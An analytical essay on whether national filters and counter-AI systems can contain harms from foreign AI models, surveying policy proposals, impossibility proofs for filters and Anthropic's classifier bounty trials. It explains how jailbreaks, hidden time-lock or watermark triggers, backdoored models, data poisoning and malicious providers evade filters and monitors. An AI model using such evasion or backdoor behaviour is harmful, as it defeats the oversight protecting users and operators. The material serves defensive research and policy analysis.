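# Can a national counter-AI system neutralise the harms of a foreign model? Classifiers, filters and their limits

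## What is proposed, and where a country could filter

A national counter-AI system is the set of filters, detectors and domestic AI models that a country would use to stop or reduce harm from a foreign model, meaning one developed or operated outside its jurisdiction. The idea borrows from spam filters, bank-fraud detection and antivirus software, which monitor messages, payments or files and block the ones that look harmful. Policy writers, most of them American, have been proposing to extend that approach to AI since at least late 2024. They worry mainly about computer intrusions, disinformation, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Several also doubt that export controls on chips, or developers' safety promises, will keep capable models away from people who would misuse them.

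A filter can stop only what passes through it, so its position matters at least as much as its quality. A control point is a place where the defender can inspect something and stop it, such as a model's interface, a network, a social platform or a company that makes DNA to order. Only some harms from foreign models pass through a control point that the defending country holds, and much of the disagreement about counter-AI systems is about how many do.

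### How the harm arrives, and who holds the control points

The most familiar case is a resident using a chatbot that runs in another country. This is a hosted model, which people can reach only through a service. The foreign operator of that service holds the power to filter traffic, keep logs and close accounts. The defending government can block the service on domestic networks, press app stores to drop it, keep it off official devices, or go to court if the operator has staff or revenue in the country. Each of these measures acts on the service as a whole. The connection between user and service is normally encrypted, so network equipment can detect that a resident is using the service but cannot read individual questions and answers.

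A model's provider may itself be a threat. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) treats the malicious provider separately from the malicious user. Such a provider can misuse what people type and give answers designed to mislead them. If the model works as an agent with access to a user's files and passwords, the provider can do anything those credentials allow. It can also change the model's behaviour at will, and only for users it chooses, so a clean result in a government test is weak evidence of what a minister's aide will get next week.

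An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. In June 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, under a permissive licence and, Lawfare reported, marketed it as something any enterprise could download and run. Someone who runs such a model privately can leave out the filters a hosted service would apply and train away the model's refusals. A government has few ways to control this, and they do not last. It can put pressure on domestic download sites and on the cloud companies that rent out chips, and it can keep the model out of public purchasing. Control over chips helps somewhat, because the most capable models need specialised hardware, though the least demanding run on an ordinary laptop. But a released model cannot be recalled if a risk turns up later. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*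 (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for a presumption against releasing the most advanced weights without independent testing.

A downloaded model can also harm the person who runs it in good faith. Its developer might have trained it to write insecure code only for particular organisations, and Rescorla considers it impractical for a customer to detect this by inspecting the weights.

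A hostile operator may run a model abroad and never offer it to anyone in the defending country. Only the effects reach that country, such as an intrusion, a phishing message, a cloned voice on the telephone or an order for materials. The defender sees neither the prompts nor the answers, and a legal order is unlikely to sway the operator. The country's companies control many of the places where the effects arrive, but the government can influence most of them only through regulation, funding or persuasion.

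| How the harm arrives | Control points in the defending country | Out of the defender's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Residents use a service hosted abroad | Network blocks, app stores, official devices and purchasing, legal pressure on the operator | Individual prompts and answers, unless the operator cooperates |
| Someone runs a downloaded open-weight model at home | Domestic download sites and rented computing, before copies spread; afterwards, the places where effects land | Prompts and answers on private hardware; copies already made |
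| A hostile operator runs a model abroad | The targets' own networks and software, mail services, social platforms, banks, phone carriers, DNA and chemical suppliers | The model and its operator; orders placed with suppliers elsewhere |

Filtering where the effects land, such as at a mail service, is also useful against hosted services and downloaded models. A phishing message looks much the same to a mail service whether its sender used a foreign chatbot, a model on a laptop or a private system in another country. These are the only control points that cover all the routes, which probably explains why so many proposals rely on them. But the defender looks late and with little context. The mail service sees one message, whereas the model's operator would have seen the request to write ten thousand.

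A country can regain control over a foreign open-weight model when a domestic company hosts it. The company can put filters around the model, and the state can require it to. These filters only affect people who use the model through that company.

### What a classifier does

A classifier is a model that labels an item as allowed or harmful. An operator can put one in front of a chatbot as an input filter, which screens what people send, or behind it as an output filter, which screens what the chatbot returns. The same kind of tool can also work away from any chatbot, labelling messages at a mail service or orders at a DNA maker. Rescorla stresses that these filters are distinct from the model they guard, even when they are AI models themselves. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. The difference matters to a defending country because a copy of the model's weights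 includes this refusal training, unless someone has removed it, but not the filters, which remain with whoever runs the service.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A high threshold might give a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the filter would catch 70 harmful exchanges, miss 30, and block about 1,000 harmless ones. A lower threshold might catch 95 of the 100, but with a false positive rate of 2% it would also block about 20,000 harmless exchanges a day. Only about one in 210 blocked exchanges would then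 be harmful. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

These figures describe how a filter performs on a fixed set of items. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes approach until something works. An input that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests of a given kind. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one through in 14 tries, because the chance that the filter catches all 14 is 0.95 to the fourteenth power, or about 0.49. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

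How well an attacker does against a detector depends on what he can see. The operator of a hosted model can see failed attempts and close the account after the third or fourth. An attacker who has his own copy of the detector can practise in private indefinitely. Rescorla expects the best evasion techniques to keep defeating current detectors of AI-made content for a similar reason, which is that the attacker can observe the detector. A national system would be exposed to this problem, because a foreign intelligence service would have little trouble obtaining a defensive model that thousands of utilities, platforms and suppliers had installed.

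### Watching the points of impact

Ali Nouri's *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes the fullest case for using AI to defend those on the receiving end of malicious AI. Nouri wants defensive AI, which he likens to a digital immune system, to become a third part of American policy alongside chip controls and developers' own safeguards. He thinks both existing measures are failing. China has responded to the chip controls by building its own hardware and networks, and he cites a Huawei cluster that outperformed Nvidia's H800 chips when running a large DeepSeek model. The safeguards, he argues, are voluntary or lightly mandated, they get far less money than work on capabilities, and nobody can enforce them on open models.

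The kind of defensive model Nouri describes learns what normal activity looks like from large records of ordinary operation and known attack patterns. It then flags anything unusual and tries to contain it, sometimes before any person has noticed. Banks already use this approach for card payments, and email providers use it for phishing. Nouri would extend it to power grids, where a model trained on normal readings could detect odd voltage flows or code running undetected at a substation before equipment is damaged. In laboratories that assemble DNA, a model built into the production process would check each requested sequence against a constantly updated database of pathogen fragments and stop the job if it found a match. On social media, models would look for signs of synthetic content and coordinated accounts before a falsehood trends.

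All of this assumes that an attack looks abnormal to a sensor the defender owns. That is fairly plausible for a substation, because voltages follow physical laws and the grid's operator has years of data. It is less plausible for an intruder who logs in with stolen credentials and behaves like an ordinary engineer. It is least plausible for disinformation, where Nouri himself says that current detection tools are not keeping up. Rescorla explains that disinformation is a different kind of problem, because a false video need not contain anything recognisably forbidden. It is objectionable because someone presents it as true, which cannot be determined from the pixels. The DNA proposal has a clear control point, but a buyer refused by one supplier can try another that does not screen, perhaps in another country. A system that acts before humans know of a problem also acts on its false positives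 before humans know of them, which could cause an outage in a power station.

Nouri's policy list includes research money for DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the national laboratories, as well as validated tools, shared standards, and playbooks for small utilities, school systems and local governments. He also wants the defensive models hardened against tampering, since they will run deep inside critical infrastructure and take in sensitive data. So the scheme depends on thousands of organisations, many with hardly any security staff, installing the defences and keeping them up to date.

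The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that objects to chip controls as the main instrument of AI policy, makes a similar argument in *You Can't Export-Control the Future*. The essay compares AI to malware rather than uranium because AI is hard to contain, easy to adapt, and most dangerous at the point of use. It argues that policy should therefore concentrate on the cloud services, programming interfaces, identity checks and monitoring tools through which people reach models. This works where there is a service to monitor, but a model on private hardware has no identity check or monitoring. The essay itself cites the spread of open-weight models as a reason why hardware controls will become less effective. For such models, the remaining option is to harden the targets, which the essay also recommends, along with spreading open-source tools for defence. The malware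 comparison suggests that hardening would only limit the harm, since malware is still widespread after decades of antivirus software.

### Building the threat in order to counter it

Zelikow and colleagues start from what an enemy could do with the most advanced models, including models that no company would ever sell. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar heads the Carnegie Endowment, Eric Schmidt ran Google, and Jason Matheny runs the RAND Corporation. They want a coalition, beginning with the American and British AI safety institutes, to assess such threats and develop countermeasures. Private laboratories would do much of the work.

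The essay compares its proposal to vaccine research. Scientists who design vaccines have to handle dangerous pathogens and sometimes develop them, so they work in high-containment laboratories. The coalition would similarly need AI models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". The essay calls this a morally challenging necessity, because building such a model may be the best way to find out how to counter it. Intelligence agencies would also learn what signs to look for when somebody else is building one. Governments would contribute what companies lack, such as classified data, law-enforcement records and readings from their own systems. The result would be a counter-model, a domestic model built or adapted to detect, block or repair what hostile AI does.

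The vaccine analogy rests on some assumptions that may not hold. A vaccine works by training an immune system the body already has, and even then success is not assured. Four decades of work on HIV had produced no licensed vaccine when the essay appeared. A defender who knows how a model finds flaws in software can tell which flaws to repair, but it is less clear what a defender could build from knowing how a model writes persuasive lies. The essay's pages on countermeasures specify who should do the work and with what data, but give no worked example of a countermeasure. A software patch or screening rule must also reach the hospitals, platforms and suppliers that need it, as a vaccine must reach people, so the coalition again faces Nouri's problem of adoption. The scheme also assumes that the coalition stays at or near the frontier, so that the dangerous model in its own laboratory resembles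 the enemy's.

The essay acknowledges that licensing, restricted access to weights and civil liability can mitigate proliferation but will not prevent it, and that both governments and criminal networks will probably get some of what they want. If restrictions fail, it proposes doing more of the same work, namely evaluating every threat at the frontier and acquiring whatever AI the countermeasures need. This is a reason to begin early, but not evidence that the countermeasures will exist.

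### Degrading the other side's systems

Military writers use "counter-AI" to mean something more aggressive. In C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), Chuck de Caro, who once did research for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, proposes to disrupt Chinese military AI by polluting the data that Chinese language models learn from, looking for flaws that result from the habits of the army's design teams and the biases of the country's leaders, and attacking the computers with microwave weapons. He cites as a precedent the foil strips that British bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. He also suggests giving secret weapons names so common or ambiguous that any search for them returns useless results.

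The radar comparison is weaker than it seems, because a radar crew had to watch the sky as it was that night, whereas a language model's developer can choose its data, clean it, and go back to last year's version. Poisoning is still a real threat. Rescorla cites an experiment that succeeded with only 250 planted examples, and he doubts that developers can completely prevent such attacks. But data planted on the open web to poison Chinese models can also end up in the training data of American ones.

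An essay on the Australian defence site The Forge defines counter-AI more broadly, as defending, exploiting and mitigating the weaknesses of AI systems. It divides the field into a defensive school (Britain and the United States), an offensive one (China and Russia), and a hybrid that it associates with Israel and Singapore. It recommends the hybrid for Australia but concedes that this would take the same resources as AI development, and probably as much time. In the meantime, it suggests two less demanding measures. A "data desert" would deny data to hostile surveillance through jamming, spoofed signals, radio silence and the removal of military documents from public sites. "Inverse logic" would flood the enemy's systems with unfamiliar behaviour, such as drones that move like flocks of birds.

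Both ideas rely on the defender having some control over what an AI system observes. The defender has this control when a system picks out ships or soldiers, because the system has to observe them. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of an AI agent that breaks into networks, since it can run into decoy machines. It is not true of a model that writes propaganda or explains laboratory technique, because such a model needs no cooperation from its target.

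Attacks that reach further into an adversary's systems carry other risks. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, considers the target's side and finds that an adversary can use cyber, physical and electromagnetic means to attack the data, algorithms and computing power behind military AI. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to a hypothetical drone attack in the Baltic region by how escalatory they seemed, and preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. Kunertova also warns that complex AI systems fail without being attacked, so a victim may struggle to tell sabotage from accident. A country that tampers with a rival's models could therefore set off a crisis, or be blamed for a fault it did not cause.

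The term "counter-AI" has no settled meaning and can mislead. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, calls for both defensive and offensive counter-AI, but means protecting one's own models from manipulation and testing them with friendly attackers, neither of which acts on a foreign model.

### Giving up on prevention

Rescorla's working draft of July 2026 rejects the premise that a government can stop determined, sophisticated users from misusing AI. He considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and does not expect the arms race with attackers to end soon. Users can remove any safeguards on open-weight models, he argues, and these models are already good enough for many harmful purposes. Illicit users will have little trouble finding them even where a government bans them. At best, a well-funded attacker has to supply his own computers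 and accept results slightly behind the frontier. If Rescorla is right, policies aimed at the model will miss the people they most need to stop, and governments should work on what happens downstream.

Downstream defences differ by domain. Against disinformation, he would have publishers and governments cryptographically sign authentic material, because detectors of fake material have very high error rates. Against cyber attack, he would secure critical systems and widely used open-source software first, and he thinks AI might make it affordable to rewrite old code in safer languages. Against weapons, he focuses on the physical world: restricting precursor chemicals, noticing attempts to buy them, and trying to detect requests to synthesise dangerous agents. Against a malicious provider, he proposes offering hosted and open-weight alternatives from developers that a country has reason to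 trust.

Nouri and Rescorla disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both would screen DNA orders and spend public money on protecting critical software. They disagree about content, where Nouri wants better detectors and Rescorla thinks detectors will fail. On cyber defence they differ in emphasis, with Nouri wanting a system that detects intruders and Rescorla preferring to remove the vulnerabilities that let them in.

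Many fraudsters and bullies are not "sophisticated" and will use whatever service is easiest. Rescorla allows for them in his discussion of fake explicit imagery, where he expects strict rules on mainstream platforms to cut the volume considerably even though specialised sites will survive. His draft does not settle the empirical question of how much of the total harm comes from skilled people, and the answer surely differs between faked nude photographs and nerve agents.

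### Neutralising and reducing

Neutralising a harm means letting no serious instance of it through, while reducing it means making it rarer, slower or more expensive. A filter that greatly reduces a harm can still fall far short of neutralising it. If a filter catches 99% of 100,000 phishing messages, 1,000 still arrive, but the country is far better off. If a filter with the same detection rate faces ten separate attempts to order the material for a pathogen, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. To push that chance below 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.9% of attempts.

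That calculation holds only if every attempt goes through the filter. If only 80% of orders go to suppliers that screen, a 99% filter stops 79% of the total, and a buyer who knows which suppliers screen will go to the others. Getting the remaining suppliers to screen would help much more than improving the classifier from 99% to 99.9%, which would do almost nothing about this gap.

The proposals do not always specify which standard they aim to meet. Nouri writes of models that "contain or neutralize threats", but also writes that the race between attackers and defenders will never end, which describes only a reduction in threats. On proliferation, Zelikow and colleagues promise only mitigation. The Forge proposes that Australia lead its region in neutralising AI threats, but the methods it suggests would at most confuse them temporarily.

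Reducing harm can still be very useful, and delay may be the most underrated way to do it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and according to Rescorla the best Chinese models have historically trailed the frontier by six months to a year, although some measurements put the newest ones level with it on certain tasks. Safeguards that keep an attacker off the best hosted models would delay him by some months, until he can download something comparable. That delay helps a hospital or a water company mainly if it uses the time to repair its software.

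## What theory shows about filters weaker than the model

Better engineering can raise a filter's detection rate, but whether any filter could reach 100% is partly a mathematical question. Several groups have published proofs, under different conditions, that none could. The most relevant to a defending country are in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). They draw heavily on cryptography, the field in which team member Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award.

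### An untrusted model between two filters

Ball and colleagues consider a powerful, untrusted model with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs. The input filter's builders can send the model test prompts and study its answers, but they cannot see its weights or architecture. Their filter must also run on much less computing power than the model. The researchers argue that a defender with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, but would then have to explain why anyone should trust the filter. The filter must also accept harmless prompts with high probability, since one that blocked everything would be safe but useless. A government gateway that screened traffic to a foreign hosted model would be in roughly this position.

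The main theorem concerns the input filter. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and an efficient way to generate adversarial prompts that draw harmful answers from it, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. The theorem implies that someone could modify any model to have this weakness while leaving its answers to nearly all innocent prompts unchanged, but not that every model already has it. Testing with ordinary prompts would probably not expose the weakness.

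The theorem counts a filter as "much faster" than the model if it takes fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where *t* is the number of steps the model takes to produce each word or piece of a word, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took well under a million. A filter with 1% of the model's computing power would take ten billion steps and fall outside it. So the theorem does not show that every filter somewhat weaker than its model must fail.

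### How the model can read what the filter cannot

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that anyone can open, but only by doing a set number of calculations one after another. Extra processors do not speed this up, because each calculation needs the result of the one before. Sealing the message takes the sender very little time. If opening it takes more time than the filter has, but no more than the model has, the model can read a message that the filter cannot.

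A filter could block a sealed message sent on its own, because it would look like gibberish. Ball and colleagues therefore hide the message in the arbitrary choices of wording that any text involves, so that the whole prompt reads like an innocent one. This works only if innocent prompts vary. A form with three tick boxes, for example, leaves no room for a hidden message. The argument also requires a model built to look for such messages, and Ball and colleagues concede that this model behaves in a contrived way.

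If the model's maker cooperates with the attacker, the results extend to any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the limit of what is practical.

| Filter | What the attacker needs | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A specially built model | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles are secure |
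| Input filter | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | All polynomial-time filters | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Input filter | A model with a published key, which the filter may also have | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption is secure |
| Output filter | A specially built model, and a kind of harm that the text does not reveal | All efficient filters, including some that run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles are secure |
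| Mitigation filter | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | All polynomial-time filters limited to certain edits | A watermark exists that survives those edits |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but most of modern cryptography rests on similar ones. The puzzle in the main theorem is more vulnerable than the other assumptions, because a large enough quantum computer would break it. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to those puzzles.

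The theorem on output filters shows that for any model, there exist a variant and a standard of harm such that the variant's answers are harmful and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original's. The standard of harm represents what would happen if somebody acted on the answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. The proof uses a standard chosen to suit the model, so the theorem applies to harms that are hard to recognise on the page, such as the paper's example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. Where harm is easy to recognise, as in plainly written bomb instructions, the paper acknowledges that an output filter is trivial to build.

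Glukhov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that a model good at following instructions can encode its answer in a form that the user can decode but the filter does not recognise. A user can also combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one. They concluded that filtering is a computer security problem, which better machine learning alone will not solve.

A mitigation filter can rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, and this might destroy some hidden messages but not all. Ball and colleagues base their argument on watermarks, the statistical marks that let a developer recognise its own model's text even after someone has edited it. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to put a signal in a prompt, and a model that holds the key can respond with something harmful. A filter limited to those edits cannot remove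 the signal, and it cannot reject the prompt without rejecting innocent ones too. The theorem depends on how robust the watermark is, however, and they note that fully provable watermarking is beyond the current state of the art. A filter that rewrote every request from scratch would probably destroy any watermark, but it would also lose some of what honest users meant.

### What safety training leaves behind

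Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider the more ordinary case where a developer has trained a model to avoid harmful answers and someone then adds a filter. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before it remains possible, however unlikely. Much current safety training plausibly fits this description. Their filter may query the model at most *q* times for each prompt, for instance by drawing *q* candidate answers, and must select one. They claim that if some prompts can still produce harmful answers, then for each *q* there is a nonzero rate of harmful output that no such filter can get below.

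The floor is greater than zero, but it can be very small. Suppose a model answers harmfully 10% of the time and the filter recognises harm perfectly. With four draws, the filter fails only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 times. With 16 draws, it would fail once in ten million billion. The floor matters in practice only when the filter cannot recognise harm. For that case, Dutt and colleagues rely partly on hidden features of the kind that Ball and colleagues use, and their appendix only sketches the proofs. The setup also gives the filter no option to refuse. A filter that can return nothing is not bound by the floor, and a national filter would normally have that option.

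Dutt and colleagues also tested several models with simple filters, raising the budget from 1 query to 64. For a small Llama model, the best of the three filter types in their results table cut the share of harmful answers from 42% to 28% at 16 queries and 26% at 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, the figures were 24%, 12% and 9%. They interpret the flattening as a "harm floor". However, the filters relied largely on keywords to judge risk, and keyword rules also determined which answers counted as harmful, so the remaining share may partly reflect crude filters and mislabelled answers. The larger model's rate was also still falling between the last two budgets.

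The paper's more useful contribution is its premise that a foreign developer's safety training makes harmful answers rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them. A defending country should therefore not count on that training to permanently reduce what its own filter has to catch.

### From a proof to a policy

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the work of Ball and colleagues as showing that jailbreaks will always exist if developers use less computing for safety than for capability. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that models with undetectable jailbreaks can exist. The theorem gives no estimate of how many real models resemble them, or of the resources an attacker would need to find a weakness in a model that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. To defend the relevance of contrived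 cases, Ball and colleagues cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it is one example, chosen because the danger turned out to be real.

Quanta also describes an experiment from October 2025 in which researchers at Berkeley disguised forbidden requests so that several commercial models could decode them but the models' filters could not. No one had rigged those models. The gap in computing power between filter and model is therefore a practical weakness in at least some products, though the experiment does not show that the weakness is permanent.

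Official bodies have begun to draw policy from proofs of this kind. In June 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The formal argument is narrower than the announcement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. The truth that the paper's checker cannot verify concerns how long a computer program must be to print a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, so the proof does not establish that a harmful prompt will get through. NIST's advice is still sensible. It recommends continuing to look for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly, until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford.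 That advice suits an organisation that runs the model and can change its guardrails, which a country facing somebody else's model often cannot do.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that whether a perfect filter can exist depends on the rules it enforces. For a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rules forbid it. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases but not for a rule against programs that would do something harmful when run, so any filter for that rule will be wrong about infinitely many texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails that vet an AI agent's programs before they run. Unlike the limit that Ball and colleagues found, these limits would hold even for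 a filter with unlimited computing power.

A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still err rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at a lower rate. They do not offer a general method for building one.

Attackers do not follow the usual pattern of use, though, and Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for the resulting loss. The expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that are hostile, times the attacker's chance of success, times the smallest loss from a success. As an invented example, suppose one use in a million is hostile, one hostile use in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $10 million. The filter then misses only one harmful exchange in ten million uses, yet the expected loss is at least $1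 per use, or $1 million a day for a service with a million daily uses. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers avoid rules of the form "the system must never output X" where X depends on meaning or effect, and instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. This seems right, and it would also make vendors' claims testable.

A defender can also accept a less useful system. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a defence which preprocesses prompts cannot respond smoothly to small changes in the prompt, preserve usefulness and make every output safe all at once. They note that the result does not rule out defences that sacrifice usefulness. The simplest of these is to refuse anything the filter cannot interpret. This would probably have stopped the disguised requests in the Berkeley experiment, but it would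 also turn away some honest users with unusual material.

A filter that refuses unintelligible prompts would still let through the prompts in the main theorem of Ball and colleagues, because those read like normal ones. To stop them, the defender would have to limit what people can type, perhaps to a menu of fixed questions, which would be enough for a tax office but not for a research laboratory.

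### A weak filter around a strong foreign model

Countries without a capable model of their own are the most exposed to the gap in computing power. A country with a trusted model as strong as the foreign one could use it as the filter, but Ball and colleagues would ask why it needed the foreign model. The foreign model might be cheaper or have a particular skill, but these reasons apply only to the countries that need the filter least. Because time-lock puzzles resist parallel computing, a poorer country could not close the gap in the theorem just by buying more processors. It would have to let the filter work for longer on each prompt, which would keep users waiting.

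The theorems of Ball and colleagues cover filters that stand outside the model, but a domestic company that hosts a foreign open-weight model can also use classifiers that read its internal activations. This access may help, but it does not guarantee a successful defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which studies how to repair a model without first detecting what is wrong with it, shows that a defender who can only query the model may in some cases do no better than relearning it from scratch. The paper cites a similar result, under cryptographic assumptions, for defenders who can inspect the model's internals.

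The contrived models in the theorems are also more plausible when the maker is hostile. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company building a machine-learning system for a client could insert a backdoor and sell the key. A foreign state could likewise put a backdoor in a model it gives away. The state could send forbidden instructions to its operatives directly, so it would gain little by using the backdoor to obtain them. The greater danger is a model that works as an agent inside the defending country, for instance reading a water company's email with permission to operate its systems. An ordinary-looking message could contain the trigger, and the theorems on shared keys imply that no practical filter on incoming messages could be sure of catching it.

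The company could still control what the agent does. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. It can block a command to open a valve without working out why the agent issued it. The method works only if the company can list the harmful actions in advance. It fails when each step looks ordinary and the harm is in the content of a file the agent writes.

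### When the filter never sees the exchange

All these theorems assume that prompts or answers pass through the filter, or that a monitor can watch the actions. A hostile operator who runs a model abroad sends nothing through the defender's filter, so the filter detects none of those exchanges, and neither more computing power nor a breakthrough in cryptography would change that. This is worse for the defender than any case in the theorems, where a filter can judge each item and may do well on most of them.

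The defender can still filter where the effects occur, but with less information than the filters in the theorems have. The output filter that Ball and colleagues study sees both the prompt and the whole answer, whereas a mail service sees only the message. The defender has a better chance of stopping intrusions than messages, because an attacker's code must eventually act on a machine in the defending country, where a monitor may be able to stop it. Propaganda has no equivalent step, since the harm happens when people read and believe it.

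## Tests of classifiers on models the defender runs

A perfect filter is provably impossible under certain conditions, but finding out how often a real one fails requires building it and paying people to try to break it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published fairly detailed accounts of two generations of such trials. Because Anthropic runs the model itself, it is about as well placed as any defender could be, and a government trying to filter someone else's model should expect to do worse.

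### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because each starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to allow and block. An example constitution for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows a chatbot to list common medications or explain school chemistry, but forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the list of permitted topics essential because it keeps the filter from blocking too much harmless material.

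The team then uses the rules to generate training examples. A version of Claude with no training in refusal writes questions that cover all the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while an automated attacker generates new jailbreaks. Contractors supply ordinary questions so that the training data also includes plenty of harmless traffic. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and run the process again without waiting for real users to ask about it.

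The researchers train two classifiers on these examples, both language models adapted to the task. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the guarded model answers. The output classifier has a harder job because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier cannot wait until the answer is complete. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

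Each training answer has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. After every token, the classifier predicts this label from the text so far, and training penalises its errors at all positions. During training, the researchers gradually replace the current prediction with the highest one so far. This matches how the service works, since one high score at any point permanently stops the answer. The classifier therefore learns to give a high score only when the evidence is good.

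### The 2025 trials

Sharma and colleagues tested prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a bounty programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Participants received ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer them all. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on this over two months, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

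None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would have given. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to an unguarded model's, the best participant answered six of the ten questions across all of their reports. One participant seemed at first to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A country that required such filters would have to test the whole installation, since a good classifier was not enough here.

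The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and cannot tell good advice from bad. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent. The calculation also applies better to amateurs than to a state laboratory, because someone with training could fill some gaps from textbooks.

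The prototype went two months without a universal jailbreak, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so no company could have sold it.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and smaller classifiers, and tested it automatically on a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computing required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the share refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, which suggests that the extra refusals mostly affect chemists and their students.

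Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a week-long challenge in February 2025 in which anybody could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

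Anthropic rightly points out that two features of the challenge helped the attackers. An automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find that out in the laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. But the participants had only a week, and prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 are small compared with what a hostile government could spend.

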